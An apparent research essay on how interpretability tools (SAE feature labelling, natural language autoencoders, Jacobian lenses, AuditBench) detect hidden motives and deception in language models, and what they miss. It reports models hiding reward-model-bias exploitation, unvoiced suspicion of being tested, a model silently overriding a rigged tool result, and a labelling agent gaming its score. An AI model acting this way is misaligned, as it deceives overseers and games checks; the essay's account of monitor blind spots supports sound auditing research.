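A conventional selection for jets with two prongs also beat the inclusive search when the signal had two prongs, but it did considerably worse than no selection when the signal had three. The anomaly methods avoided this kind of failure but gave up some sensitivity to any particular signal. Vami reports the largest gain for a signal with six prongs in each jet, where discovery required a production rate 6.4 times lower than in the inclusive search.

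CMS also tested the approach on a particle known to be in the real data. It trained a classifier on jets without labels showing which ones came from top quarks, and the masses of the selected jets had a clear peak near the top quark's mass. Physicists then examined which properties had most influenced the score and found that the unusual jets had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and had three prongs, as expected for top quarks.

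This was a stronger test than AXOL1TL's muon peaks because the physicists detected the particle and also recovered its properties from the anomaly. But they had chosen the classifier's inputs, which included jet mass, a score for bottom quarks and measures of the number of prongs. The classifier could not have learned to detect a particle that differed from the background only in ways those inputs didn't capture.

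In the search itself, none of the methods found a significant excess. The largest excess, from a variant of CATHODE that also looks for bottom quarks, was 2.9 standard deviations at a mass of 2,300 GeV. CMS tested about 40 masses with several methods. If that amounted to 250 independent tests, chance would produce at least one excess that large about 38% of the time. The tests overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the excess still isn't very surprising.

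CMS used the result to set upper limits on several kinds of hypothetical particle, most of which nobody had searched for in this mass range. Each limit depended on a simulation of the particle, so CMS could set limits only on particles that someone had already described, even though the search could have discovered others.

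## Labelling millions of features automatically

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come without names, unlike the inputs to CMS's jet classifiers, which physicists chose knowing what each one meant. Before an auditor can search a model for deception, somebody has to work out which of several million features respond to deception. Researchers now give that job to other language models.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Its software, Delphi, collects text that activates a feature, has a language model label the feature, and scores the label by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Every step loses some information, starting before Delphi runs.

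### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

A labelling pipeline can describe only what the SAE has extracted. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give a common training objective for SAEs:

loss = (squared distance between activation and reconstruction) + λ × (sum of feature strengths)

The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalises feature strength. Suppose a concept has its own direction in the dictionary, of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and is present in an activation with strength a. The loss is then lowest when the feature strength f minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a concept of strength 5 gets a feature strength of 4, and one of strength 0.8 gets zero. SAEs that keep only a fixed number of features, like the Qwen Team's, also lose weak concepts.

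A rare concept may never get a direction, because training minimises the average loss over all tokens. If a concept of strength 5 occurs on one token in ten million, ignoring it adds only 0.0000025 to that average.

An auditor can easily compute the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation. In the SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, this error accounted for up to 35% of the variance. Delphi labels only features, so it doesn't describe the error. The error doesn't lower any label's score either, so every feature in a dictionary could have a perfect label while a third of the variance remained undescribed.

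### One feature in Delphi

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their method with a feature that is active on phrases such as "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "a return of responsibility". Delphi finds such phrases by running the model on 10 million tokens of web text, cut into 256-token pieces, and recording where each feature is active.

In SAEs with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer never fired on this text, and another 15% fired no more than 200 times. Most of the silent features do work, but they need different input to fire. The share that never fired fell to 5% with pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, and to 1% with a text collection closer to the training data, even in the shorter pieces.

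Which features get labels depends on the chosen text. A feature that fires only when a model is far into a coding session and considering whether to delete a log could easily never fire in 10 million tokens of web pages. This problem is worse in large dictionaries. In a smaller SAE, with 16,000 features, only about 10% of features fired fewer than 200 times.

Delphi next shows Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the activating words marked. Llama labelled the feature above as words for movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift". Thirty-two tokens are about two lines of print, so Paulo and colleagues don't expect good labels for features that depend on longer passages.

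The choice of examples also affects the label. If the prompt contains only the strongest activations, Llama writes a precise label that fits those well and the weaker ones badly. If the examples come from the whole range, the label covers more but can become too vague to be useful. Even a random selection can still miss a rare second meaning. If 1% of a feature's activations have that meaning, there is a 67% chance that 40 random examples include none of them.

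Another language model then scores the label. In the detection test, it gets the label and a mixture of texts, half of which activate the feature, and has to pick those out:

detection score = (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected) / 2

Random guessing scores 50%. A second test, fuzzing, is to decide whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature. Human ratings of a sample of labels agreed best with fuzzing scores (rank correlation 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection).

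Testing labels on an even mixture of texts that activate the feature and texts that don't penalises broad labels too lightly. A label that wrongly accepts 5% of the non-activating texts loses only 2.5 points. But a typical feature is active in fewer than one context in 10,000, so in ordinary text the same label would fit at least 500 irrelevant passages for every relevant one.

The tests are harsh on features that are easier to describe by their effects. One feature in Gemma makes the model write words connected with reputation, but no simple description of the preceding text predicts when it will fire, and its detection score was about 60%. For such features, Paulo and colleagues devised an intervention score. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, and measure how much more probable the label becomes to a second model that reads the result:

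intervention score = average log p(label | altered text) − average log p(label | normal text)

Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure, so an auditor who discards low-scoring labels to save time will tend to discard these features.

The auditor still has to find the right feature using the labels that remain. A search for "deception" will miss a feature whose label mentions only its other meaning, and it may return several features that look equally good. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt when researchers suppressed it. A mistake in choosing features carries over to any pipeline that uses them to flag transcripts, as Anthropic's did for Claude Mythos Preview.

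### When human experts score worse

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne hand-checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B and judged that 19 labels failed. Seven covered too little or too much, seven described a feature's input when the feature was really about the output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or far too long. One label was an 89-word list of days of the week and time ranges. The researchers described the same feature in 14 words, as responding to temporal information in formal event announcements.

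They then built an agent that could test its own labels, by writing new sentences to see whether the feature fired or by strengthening the feature to see what the model wrote. They also asked human interpretability experts to label features with similar tools. The results for the 27 features that all three labelled were:

| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
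| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary compares 58% for the humans with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. That overstates the gap, because 58% is a detection score and the other two figures are averages. The humans' average was 68%, still clearly the lowest.

The experts had written their labels to cover weak activations, edge cases and effects on the output. For a feature that responds to "so far", Delphi's label was just that phrase and scored 97.5% on detection. The human label added "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. Another human label described its feature as anticipating a word related to applications. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider this the correct mechanism, but it scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. A filter that dropped labels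 below 70% would discard the label they consider correct and keep Delphi's.

Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence that the SAE's features limit how well any method can score, because many of them have no clean meaning that fits in a sentence. Consistent with this, the best score by any method averaged 77% for the features spread over the most words and 92% for those concentrated on one word, though each group had only five features. It also fits their observation that more than 98% of activations are weaker and noisier than the clean top examples.

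But the humans' low scores look more like a problem with the scorer. On the embedding test, which compares numerical representations of the label and the text, the humans' labels scored within two points of the others. The gap appears only when a language model has to apply the label. One human label held up in manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection. A label with no information should score about 50%, so the scorer was probably misreading this one. The scorer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Paulo and colleagues had found that smaller scorers give lower scores. They also found that human labels scored about the same as those written by language models.

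Repeating the test with a stronger scorer would help separate the two explanations. If the human labels closed the gap, the old scorer was limiting their scores. If diffuse features stayed near 77%, the limit would more likely be the features themselves.

Optimising for the score has side effects. The agent once reworded a label 45 times to gain two points, without investigating the feature any further. It rarely tested a feature's effects on the output, because doing so didn't raise the score. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a label and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent.

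### Do interesting features help people?

An accurate feature label can still be useless. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) tested for this on training runs of Qwen3-235B as an agent for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal. The features came from an SAE for a different model, Gemma 3 27B, which processed the transcripts, so they could capture only what appeared in the agent's text, including its written reasoning.

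The researchers looked for features that became more or less active during training, so a habit that the agent had throughout would not stand out. A language model labelled each candidate and rated its "Interestingness" from 1 to 5. Candidates rated below 3 were discarded. The instructions reserved a 5 for bugs, failures and significant learned behaviour, and gave a 1 to formatting or punctuation. Another step grouped similar features, such as references to Napoleon and royal titles.

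The researchers also ran the grouping without the interestingness filter, and about the same share of groups passed their automated check. The filter therefore saved work but barely improved the groups' quality, and some of the features it removed could probably have contributed to useful groups. Nobody counted the useful features it dropped, so the comparison doesn't measure the filter's efficiency.

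Dull features can be important. One of the two training runs failed to improve, and the clearest early sign was a feature for correctly using the command that ends a phase of the game. The feature began rising in the successful run at step 6, three steps before the rewards diverged, but stayed flat in the other. In another case, the features showed the agent sending duplicate messages, which earned it a small reward. The researchers investigated by hand and found that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

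For the automated check, three language models saw two short samples, one from early in training and one from late, and had to pick the later one. They did this with and without a hypothesis such as "imperial role-play increases with training". A hypothesis passed if it raised their accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Of 29 grouped features, 26 (90%) passed.

This check was easier to pass than it sounds because, for a hypothesis about an increase, the late sample came from a place where the feature was active, while the early sample was random. Even a behaviour that was equally common throughout training would usually appear in the late sample and not in the early one. The test therefore mainly shows that a model can recognise the behaviour from its description. When the researchers drew both samples at random, the average gain for SAE features fell only from 8 points to 7, but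 both averages are small beside the gains of 34 to 53 points for the five grouped features they highlight.

In the first user study, three developers of the Diplomacy training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing their source. Fourteen came from a language model that had read summaries of the transcripts, 20 from single features and 20 from grouped features. The developers judged, yes or no, whether each hypothesis was helpful and whether they could apply it clearly to new examples.

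The second study tested whether the hypotheses helped. It collected 277 responses from 32 volunteers on 18 hypotheses, with five pairs of samples for each hypothesis. Participants judged five pairs without a hypothesis and the same five with one, and could answer at most ten questions each.

| Source of hypotheses | Passed automated check | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
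|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's summaries | 3 of 14 | 90% | 86% | 1 of 6 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 63% | 72% | not tested |
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 | 85% | 83% | 7 of 12 |

The developers liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but these were the least useful to volunteers trying to pick the later sample from a pair. Without a hypothesis, volunteers were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Averaged over hypotheses, their accuracy was 57% with a grouped feature and 32% with a hypothesis from summaries. Their accuracy was 100% with the best grouped feature, which was about dividing the map into spheres of influence. It was 20% with the one about foreign languages, partly because several of the pairs contained no foreign language.

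Some hints may have scored badly because of how they were worded. Three of the lowest scores went to hints about behaviour that decreases with training, such as tool errors. To use such a hint, a volunteer has to choose the sample that shows less of the behaviour, which is easy to get backwards. Summaries also tend to describe a strategy that plays out over a whole game, and 250 tokens may be too few to show it.

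The samples were small. If half the responses came with a hypothesis, each hypothesis had about eight responses. Someone who is right 48% of the time would get at least six of eight right 12% of the time, so about two of the 18 hypotheses would reach 75% or more by chance alone. Five reached 75%, so some of the benefit is probably real, but the ranking of individual hypotheses is unreliable. All the reported gains also use the same 48% baseline, so a hypothesis that happened to get easy pairs looks better than it is.

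An untrained agent may have benefited more from the labels. The researchers added ten hypotheses from grouped features to its instructions, and its average score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report p = 0.006 for ten games in each condition, but the averages and spreads they give produce that value only with 20 games in each. With ten, p would be about 0.06.

### Agents that test their labels

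A labelling agent can run experiments that Delphi doesn't. SAGE, built by Han and colleagues, starts with four possible explanations of a feature. For each one, it writes text that should activate the feature, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. It can accept several explanations, so a second meaning need not be lost. *NeuronScope* (2026) has a similar aim for single neurons. It sorts a neuron's activating texts by meaning and labels each group separately.

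Experiments can also narrow a label. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, described one feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and concluded that the feature responded to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They measured whether a label could be used to write text that activates the feature. In one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, SAGE scored 0.67 and Neuronpedia 0.12. Some gain was to be expected, because SAGE refines its labels using much the same test. The gains were smaller for predicting where features would fire in new text. SAGE scored 0.65 to 0.83 on that task, and Neuronpedia scored 0.52 to 0.70. SAGE bases its first explanations on the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly,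 so it can easily miss a meaning that appears only in weaker examples.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. If two quite different labels do about equally well, InterpAgent reports both and flags the feature as having several meanings. In one case, the starting label was about understanding technology, but refinement showed that the feature responded to informal French.

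For each feature, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked the original label against versions from up to four rounds of refinement. A refined label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the labeller, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five labels were equally good, one of the four refined ones would come first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first nearly twice as often as expected by chance. The rankings therefore don't show that refinement does better than writing five labels and keeping the best.

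InterpAgent's other half searches for the right feature. An auditor supplies groups of prompts, such as requests about explosives and harmless requests, and InterpAgent looks for features that are more active in one group. Because this search doesn't rely on labels written in advance, it can still find a badly labelled feature. But it produces so many candidates that a language model screens them, and in the language tests the model kept only 0.2–4.0%. This screen is another interestingness filter, and the share it keeps doesn't show how many good features it rejects.

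When working on SAE features, neither system can recover what the SAE failed to reconstruct. InterpAgent also works directly on neurons, which avoids that loss.

### Neurons instead of SAE features

Language models contain blocks of neurons called MLPs, and each neuron adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by its activation a, to the model's running state:

output of the block = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

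An MLP block computes its output as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each neuron. This sum is exact, so it leaves no remainder, unlike the similar sum an SAE learns. It doesn't cover the attention layers, which move information between tokens. If an auditor reads only the most active neurons, the contributions of the others form a new remainder.

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because a neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for neurons scored well below labels for SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reconsider neurons by examining what each one adds to the output. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

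One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Interpreting neurons by their output can therefore recover some of the meaning that Delphi's tests miss, and the same approach could be used on SAE features.

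Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also conclude that neurons can be described concisely and predicted. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes. A label based on a few dozen examples could easily leave out the second use. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. If he is right, much of what an SAE loses is lost in separating concepts that were already mostly separate.

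Shone and Dunlap tested how useful neurons are for safety in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better filter for harms that auditors already have examples of, while neurons are more useful when no examples exist.

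Using neurons still requires choosing among them. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a similarity search select neurons based on the examples that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and their effects on the output. Working with neurons directly avoids the SAE's reconstruction loss, but the selection can still miss a neuron that rarely fires or whose important use appears only in weak activations.

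## Translating activations into text, and what is left out

Even with a well-labelled dictionary of features, an auditor still has to work out which features matter on a given token. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, writes a few short paragraphs about a single activation without using a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models, and Anthropic has used the method in its audits of new models before release.

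### From activation to paragraph and back

An NLA consists of two language models. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

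Here h is the activation, which Anthropic first scales to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Anthropic trains the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for explanations that lead to closer reconstructions.

This training needs no examples of correct explanations, but it needs a starting point because an untrained verbalizer produced nonsense. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model "must be thinking about" where each snippet ended. It first trained both halves of the NLA on these summaries. The earliest explanations therefore reflect Claude's guesses from the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

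The reconstruction score may not reveal those biases. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which NLAs that started from different summaries reconstructed activations about equally well, although some wrote much more plausible explanations than others.

### What the score leaves out

Anthropic reports the quality of a reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

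FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone brought the NLAs to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning brought them to 0.6–0.8.

An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstructions account for 70% of the variance in the activations, not that the explanations contain 70% of what the model represented. The missing 30% may include facts that the verbalizer left out, details that the reconstructor couldn't recover exactly from the explanation, such as how strongly the model represented a concept, and numerical variation of no interest to an auditor. The score doesn't separate these. It is also an average, and the NLAs were trained mostly on text similar to pretraining data, so it could be lower for a long coding session.

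A small signal can be decisive even though it contributes little variance. Suppose the variance is 1 and a component of length 0.1 represents the thought "this is a test". Its squared length is 0.01, so omitting it from an explanation lowers the FVE for that activation from about 0.70 to 0.69. If the thought is also rare, omitting it has almost no effect on the average FVE, as with rare concepts in an SAE.

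Lek and colleagues found that some information earns no reward even when it is large. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that rules out east and west halves the possibilities. But north and south average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before. In general, the lowest expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Here μ is zero with or without the explanation, so the verbalizer gains nothing by writing it.

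More training can also make an NLA less useful for some purposes. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and tested what people could learn from the explanations. Early training improved the results on every test. With further training, the explanations got worse at revealing when a book was written and what method the model had used for a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may have improved the reconstruction score too little to be included in a short text.

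### Invented details

NLAs also add details that aren't in the input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one on a couplet about a man and a carrot, an explanation quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. For a text on Korean history, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text.

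The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during Anthropic's training. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open-weight models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. This somewhat overstates the error rate, because a correct report of a thought that the text didn't imply would also count as unsupported.

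Training does not directly penalise false claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor to score explanations. The right explanation scored better than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing given 35 trials and a standard error of 6.7 points.

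Lek and colleagues changed the reward by training the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, instead of a single best guess. For Gemma 3 12B, this cut the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, and the explanations remained about as useful for answering questions.

### Trusting what repeats

Because of these inventions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes in the explanations and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. They tested this on the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. The test covered only claims about the text, since claims about the model's thoughts can't be checked against a known answer.

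The advice is also a filter. Suppose an auditor accepts a concept only if it appears in the explanations of at least three of ten neighbouring tokens. Suppose also that the verbalizer has a 60% chance of mentioning a concept at a token where the model represents it and a 5% chance at a token where the model doesn't, independently for each token.

| What the model represents | Chance that the auditor accepts it |
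|---|---|
| The concept at all ten tokens | 99% |
| The concept at one token | 5% |
| The concept at none of them | 1% |

The rule removes nearly all inventions, but it also removes almost as large a share of the concepts that the model represents at only one token. The 5% of single-token concepts that pass do so by luck, because the verbalizer must also invent the concept at two neighbouring tokens.

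Some signals that auditors care about appear only briefly. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that Anthropic had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. That conclusion depends on the timing of the references, which a strict repetition rule would have removed. It also assumes that the NLA would have detected a plan if there had been one.

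An auditor could instead generate several explanations of the same token. The verbalizer's output varies between attempts, so an invention that appears only once would stand out, while a concept found at only that token could still recur. This wouldn't catch an invention that appears every time.

Averaging activations has a similar effect to the repetition rule. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens so that one explanation could cover them all. In a window of 16 tokens, a concept present at only one of them shrinks to a sixteenth of its strength. When they tested models trained to conceal a secret word, the explanations revealed the word mostly at the start of the reply, and the recovery rate fell steadily as the window widened. But when the model had made up a fact over a longer passage, wider windows made the fabrication easier to detect, until they extended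 beyond the passage.

### Which tokens get an explanation

Auditors can check for repetition only at the tokens they read. Writing hundreds of tokens about each activation is so slow that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million explanations to find where useful ones occur. On three of their four datasets, only 1–30% of positions gave an explanation about the threat they were looking for. They also ranked positions using simple features of the chat's structure, such as who wrote a token and how close it was to the reply. On three datasets, reading only the top 5% of positions kept about 96% of the success rate of reading them all. But they trained the ranking on labelled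 examples of the same threats, so it might do much worse on a threat that appears in a different part of the transcript.

Choosing tokens at random avoids that bias but easily misses a brief signal. If 20 tokens in a reply of 5,000 reveal something, a random sample of 50 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them.

### Replies in the wrong language

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on five such transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. The explanations mentioned the reply's language well before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian transcript, the mentions started before the user's only obvious cue, the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with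 "champagne".

The model seemed to persistently represent the user as someone whose first language was not English. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found such data. This is the NLA's most convincing find, because the data exist whether or not the explanations were accurate. A repetition rule also favours finds like this one, since the signal persisted over many tokens.

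### Unspoken suspicion of a test

No record exists to confirm what a model believed. To look for unspoken awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as aware if any explanation referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both conversations about designing tests. The rate of flagged transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on ordinary use of Claude.ai.

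The researchers checked the measure by varying how much the situation seemed like a test. When they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, the measured rate of awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the direction. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic never raised the rate, though some of the reductions were within the noise.

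The rewritten prompts are the better check because they don't edit the activations. Adding a direction to an activation could make the verbalizer mention tests even if the model didn't believe it was in one. But the realistic prompts also look less like exam questions, so a verbalizer that only described the format would produce the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, not that a rate of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

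The measure can also be too low. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the model voiced its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected it. Random sampling explains part of this gap, since the model stated its suspicion in a small part of a long response. But even the explanations for tokens right next to the statement didn't mention a test, so the verbalizer was also leaving out information.

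### An audit of a misaligned model

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help to uncover a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew these behaviours were documented as reward model biases.

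Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show one of its odd habits, ran the NLA over the response and found a reference to known reward-model biases.

That is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. Repeating the audit would raise the chance of getting at least one correct report, but someone would still have to tell it apart from the wrong ones.

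What the agent found depended on which token it read and, even more, on which layer. References to reward models appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the model's turn. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got these results from a layer just before the middle of the network. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through, the depth the team used for most of its other work, often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Reading more tokens at that later layer would not have helped to reveal this motive.

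The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information from the invented study. Some of the references may have come from those weights rather than from the activations. They would be just as useful to an auditor looking for the motive, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence of what the activations contained.

### Words without a verbalizer

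*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, introduced another way to get words from activations. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. A small change to the activation h at one token changes the final-layer activations at that token and all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect, and the lens averages it over many positions in a thousand prompts:

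J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(this layer, token t), for t′ at or after t

readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of tokens.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. Replacing the spider direction with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. The lens doesn't use a second model to write a description, so its output can't contain a fabricated explanation, as an NLA's can. But it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

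In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary results, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a successor, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also removes spurious words from the results and calculates the Jacobians with a cleaner method taken from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than either earlier lens.

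The final J++ lens is one matrix per layer, so it still gives a readout for an activation from a discarded cluster. But that matrix is based on the activations that were easiest to put into words. Discarding a cluster improves the lens if the cluster reads out badly because its gradients are noisy. A cluster can also read out badly because the model is doing something there that has little to do with words, in which case discarding it makes the lens clearer by leaving that activity out. The filter for spurious words carries a similar risk, since a word that looks out of place may be the one an auditor needs.

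### Computation without words

In Anthropic's experiments with the original lens, at least 90% of the variance in activations lay outside the directions that the lens reads. The researchers also split the representation of a concept into the parts inside and outside these directions. The inside part had only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part.

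This is direct evidence that variance is a poor guide to importance. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 could in principle omit everything the Jacobian lens reads. NLAs probably capture some of it, since one revealed the model planning the rhyme of a couplet.

But the larger part of the activations, which the readouts leave out, also affects what the model does. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 text with lines of a fixed width and had it continue. The model broke lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the readouts. The model answered 46, and the same replacement changed its answer to 65.

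In another experiment, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage. The model answered French when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model in a commentary that Anthropic published.

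The lens can therefore give an auditor evidence about what a model is reasoning with, but much weaker evidence about what it does automatically. Some misconduct does appear in the readouts, as when the lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. But if a model had learned to flatter users as automatically as it breaks lines, the word "flattery" might never appear. Asking about the behaviour could bring it into the readout, as with the line lengths, but the auditor would have to know what to ask.

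An NLA is less restricted, because the verbalizer takes the whole activation as input and can describe things the model wouldn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better with NLA explanations of its activations than with the essays for nearly every wording of the question.

Other information may be hard to describe in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it. An NLA would still write fluent paragraphs about an activation containing the trigger, and the auditor couldn't tell from them that anything was missing. The reconstruction error for that token might be unusually large, which would be a reason to examine it with another tool. But if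 the trigger accounted for only 1% of the variance, the error would look normal.

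## Testing investigator agents on models with planted behaviours

An auditor can measure how much a tool misses by trying it on a model with a known flaw, much as physicists add simulated signals to their data to test a search. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have such a flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms and had an investigator agent try to identify each one's flaw. Because the researchers knew the flaws, the share of runs in which the agent found them directly measures efficiency.

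### The benchmark

All 56 models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Flattery and self-promotion appear in many ordinary replies, but other behaviours appear only in particular settings. One makes the model give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Another makes it hide messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it interprets its task as generating synthetic data.

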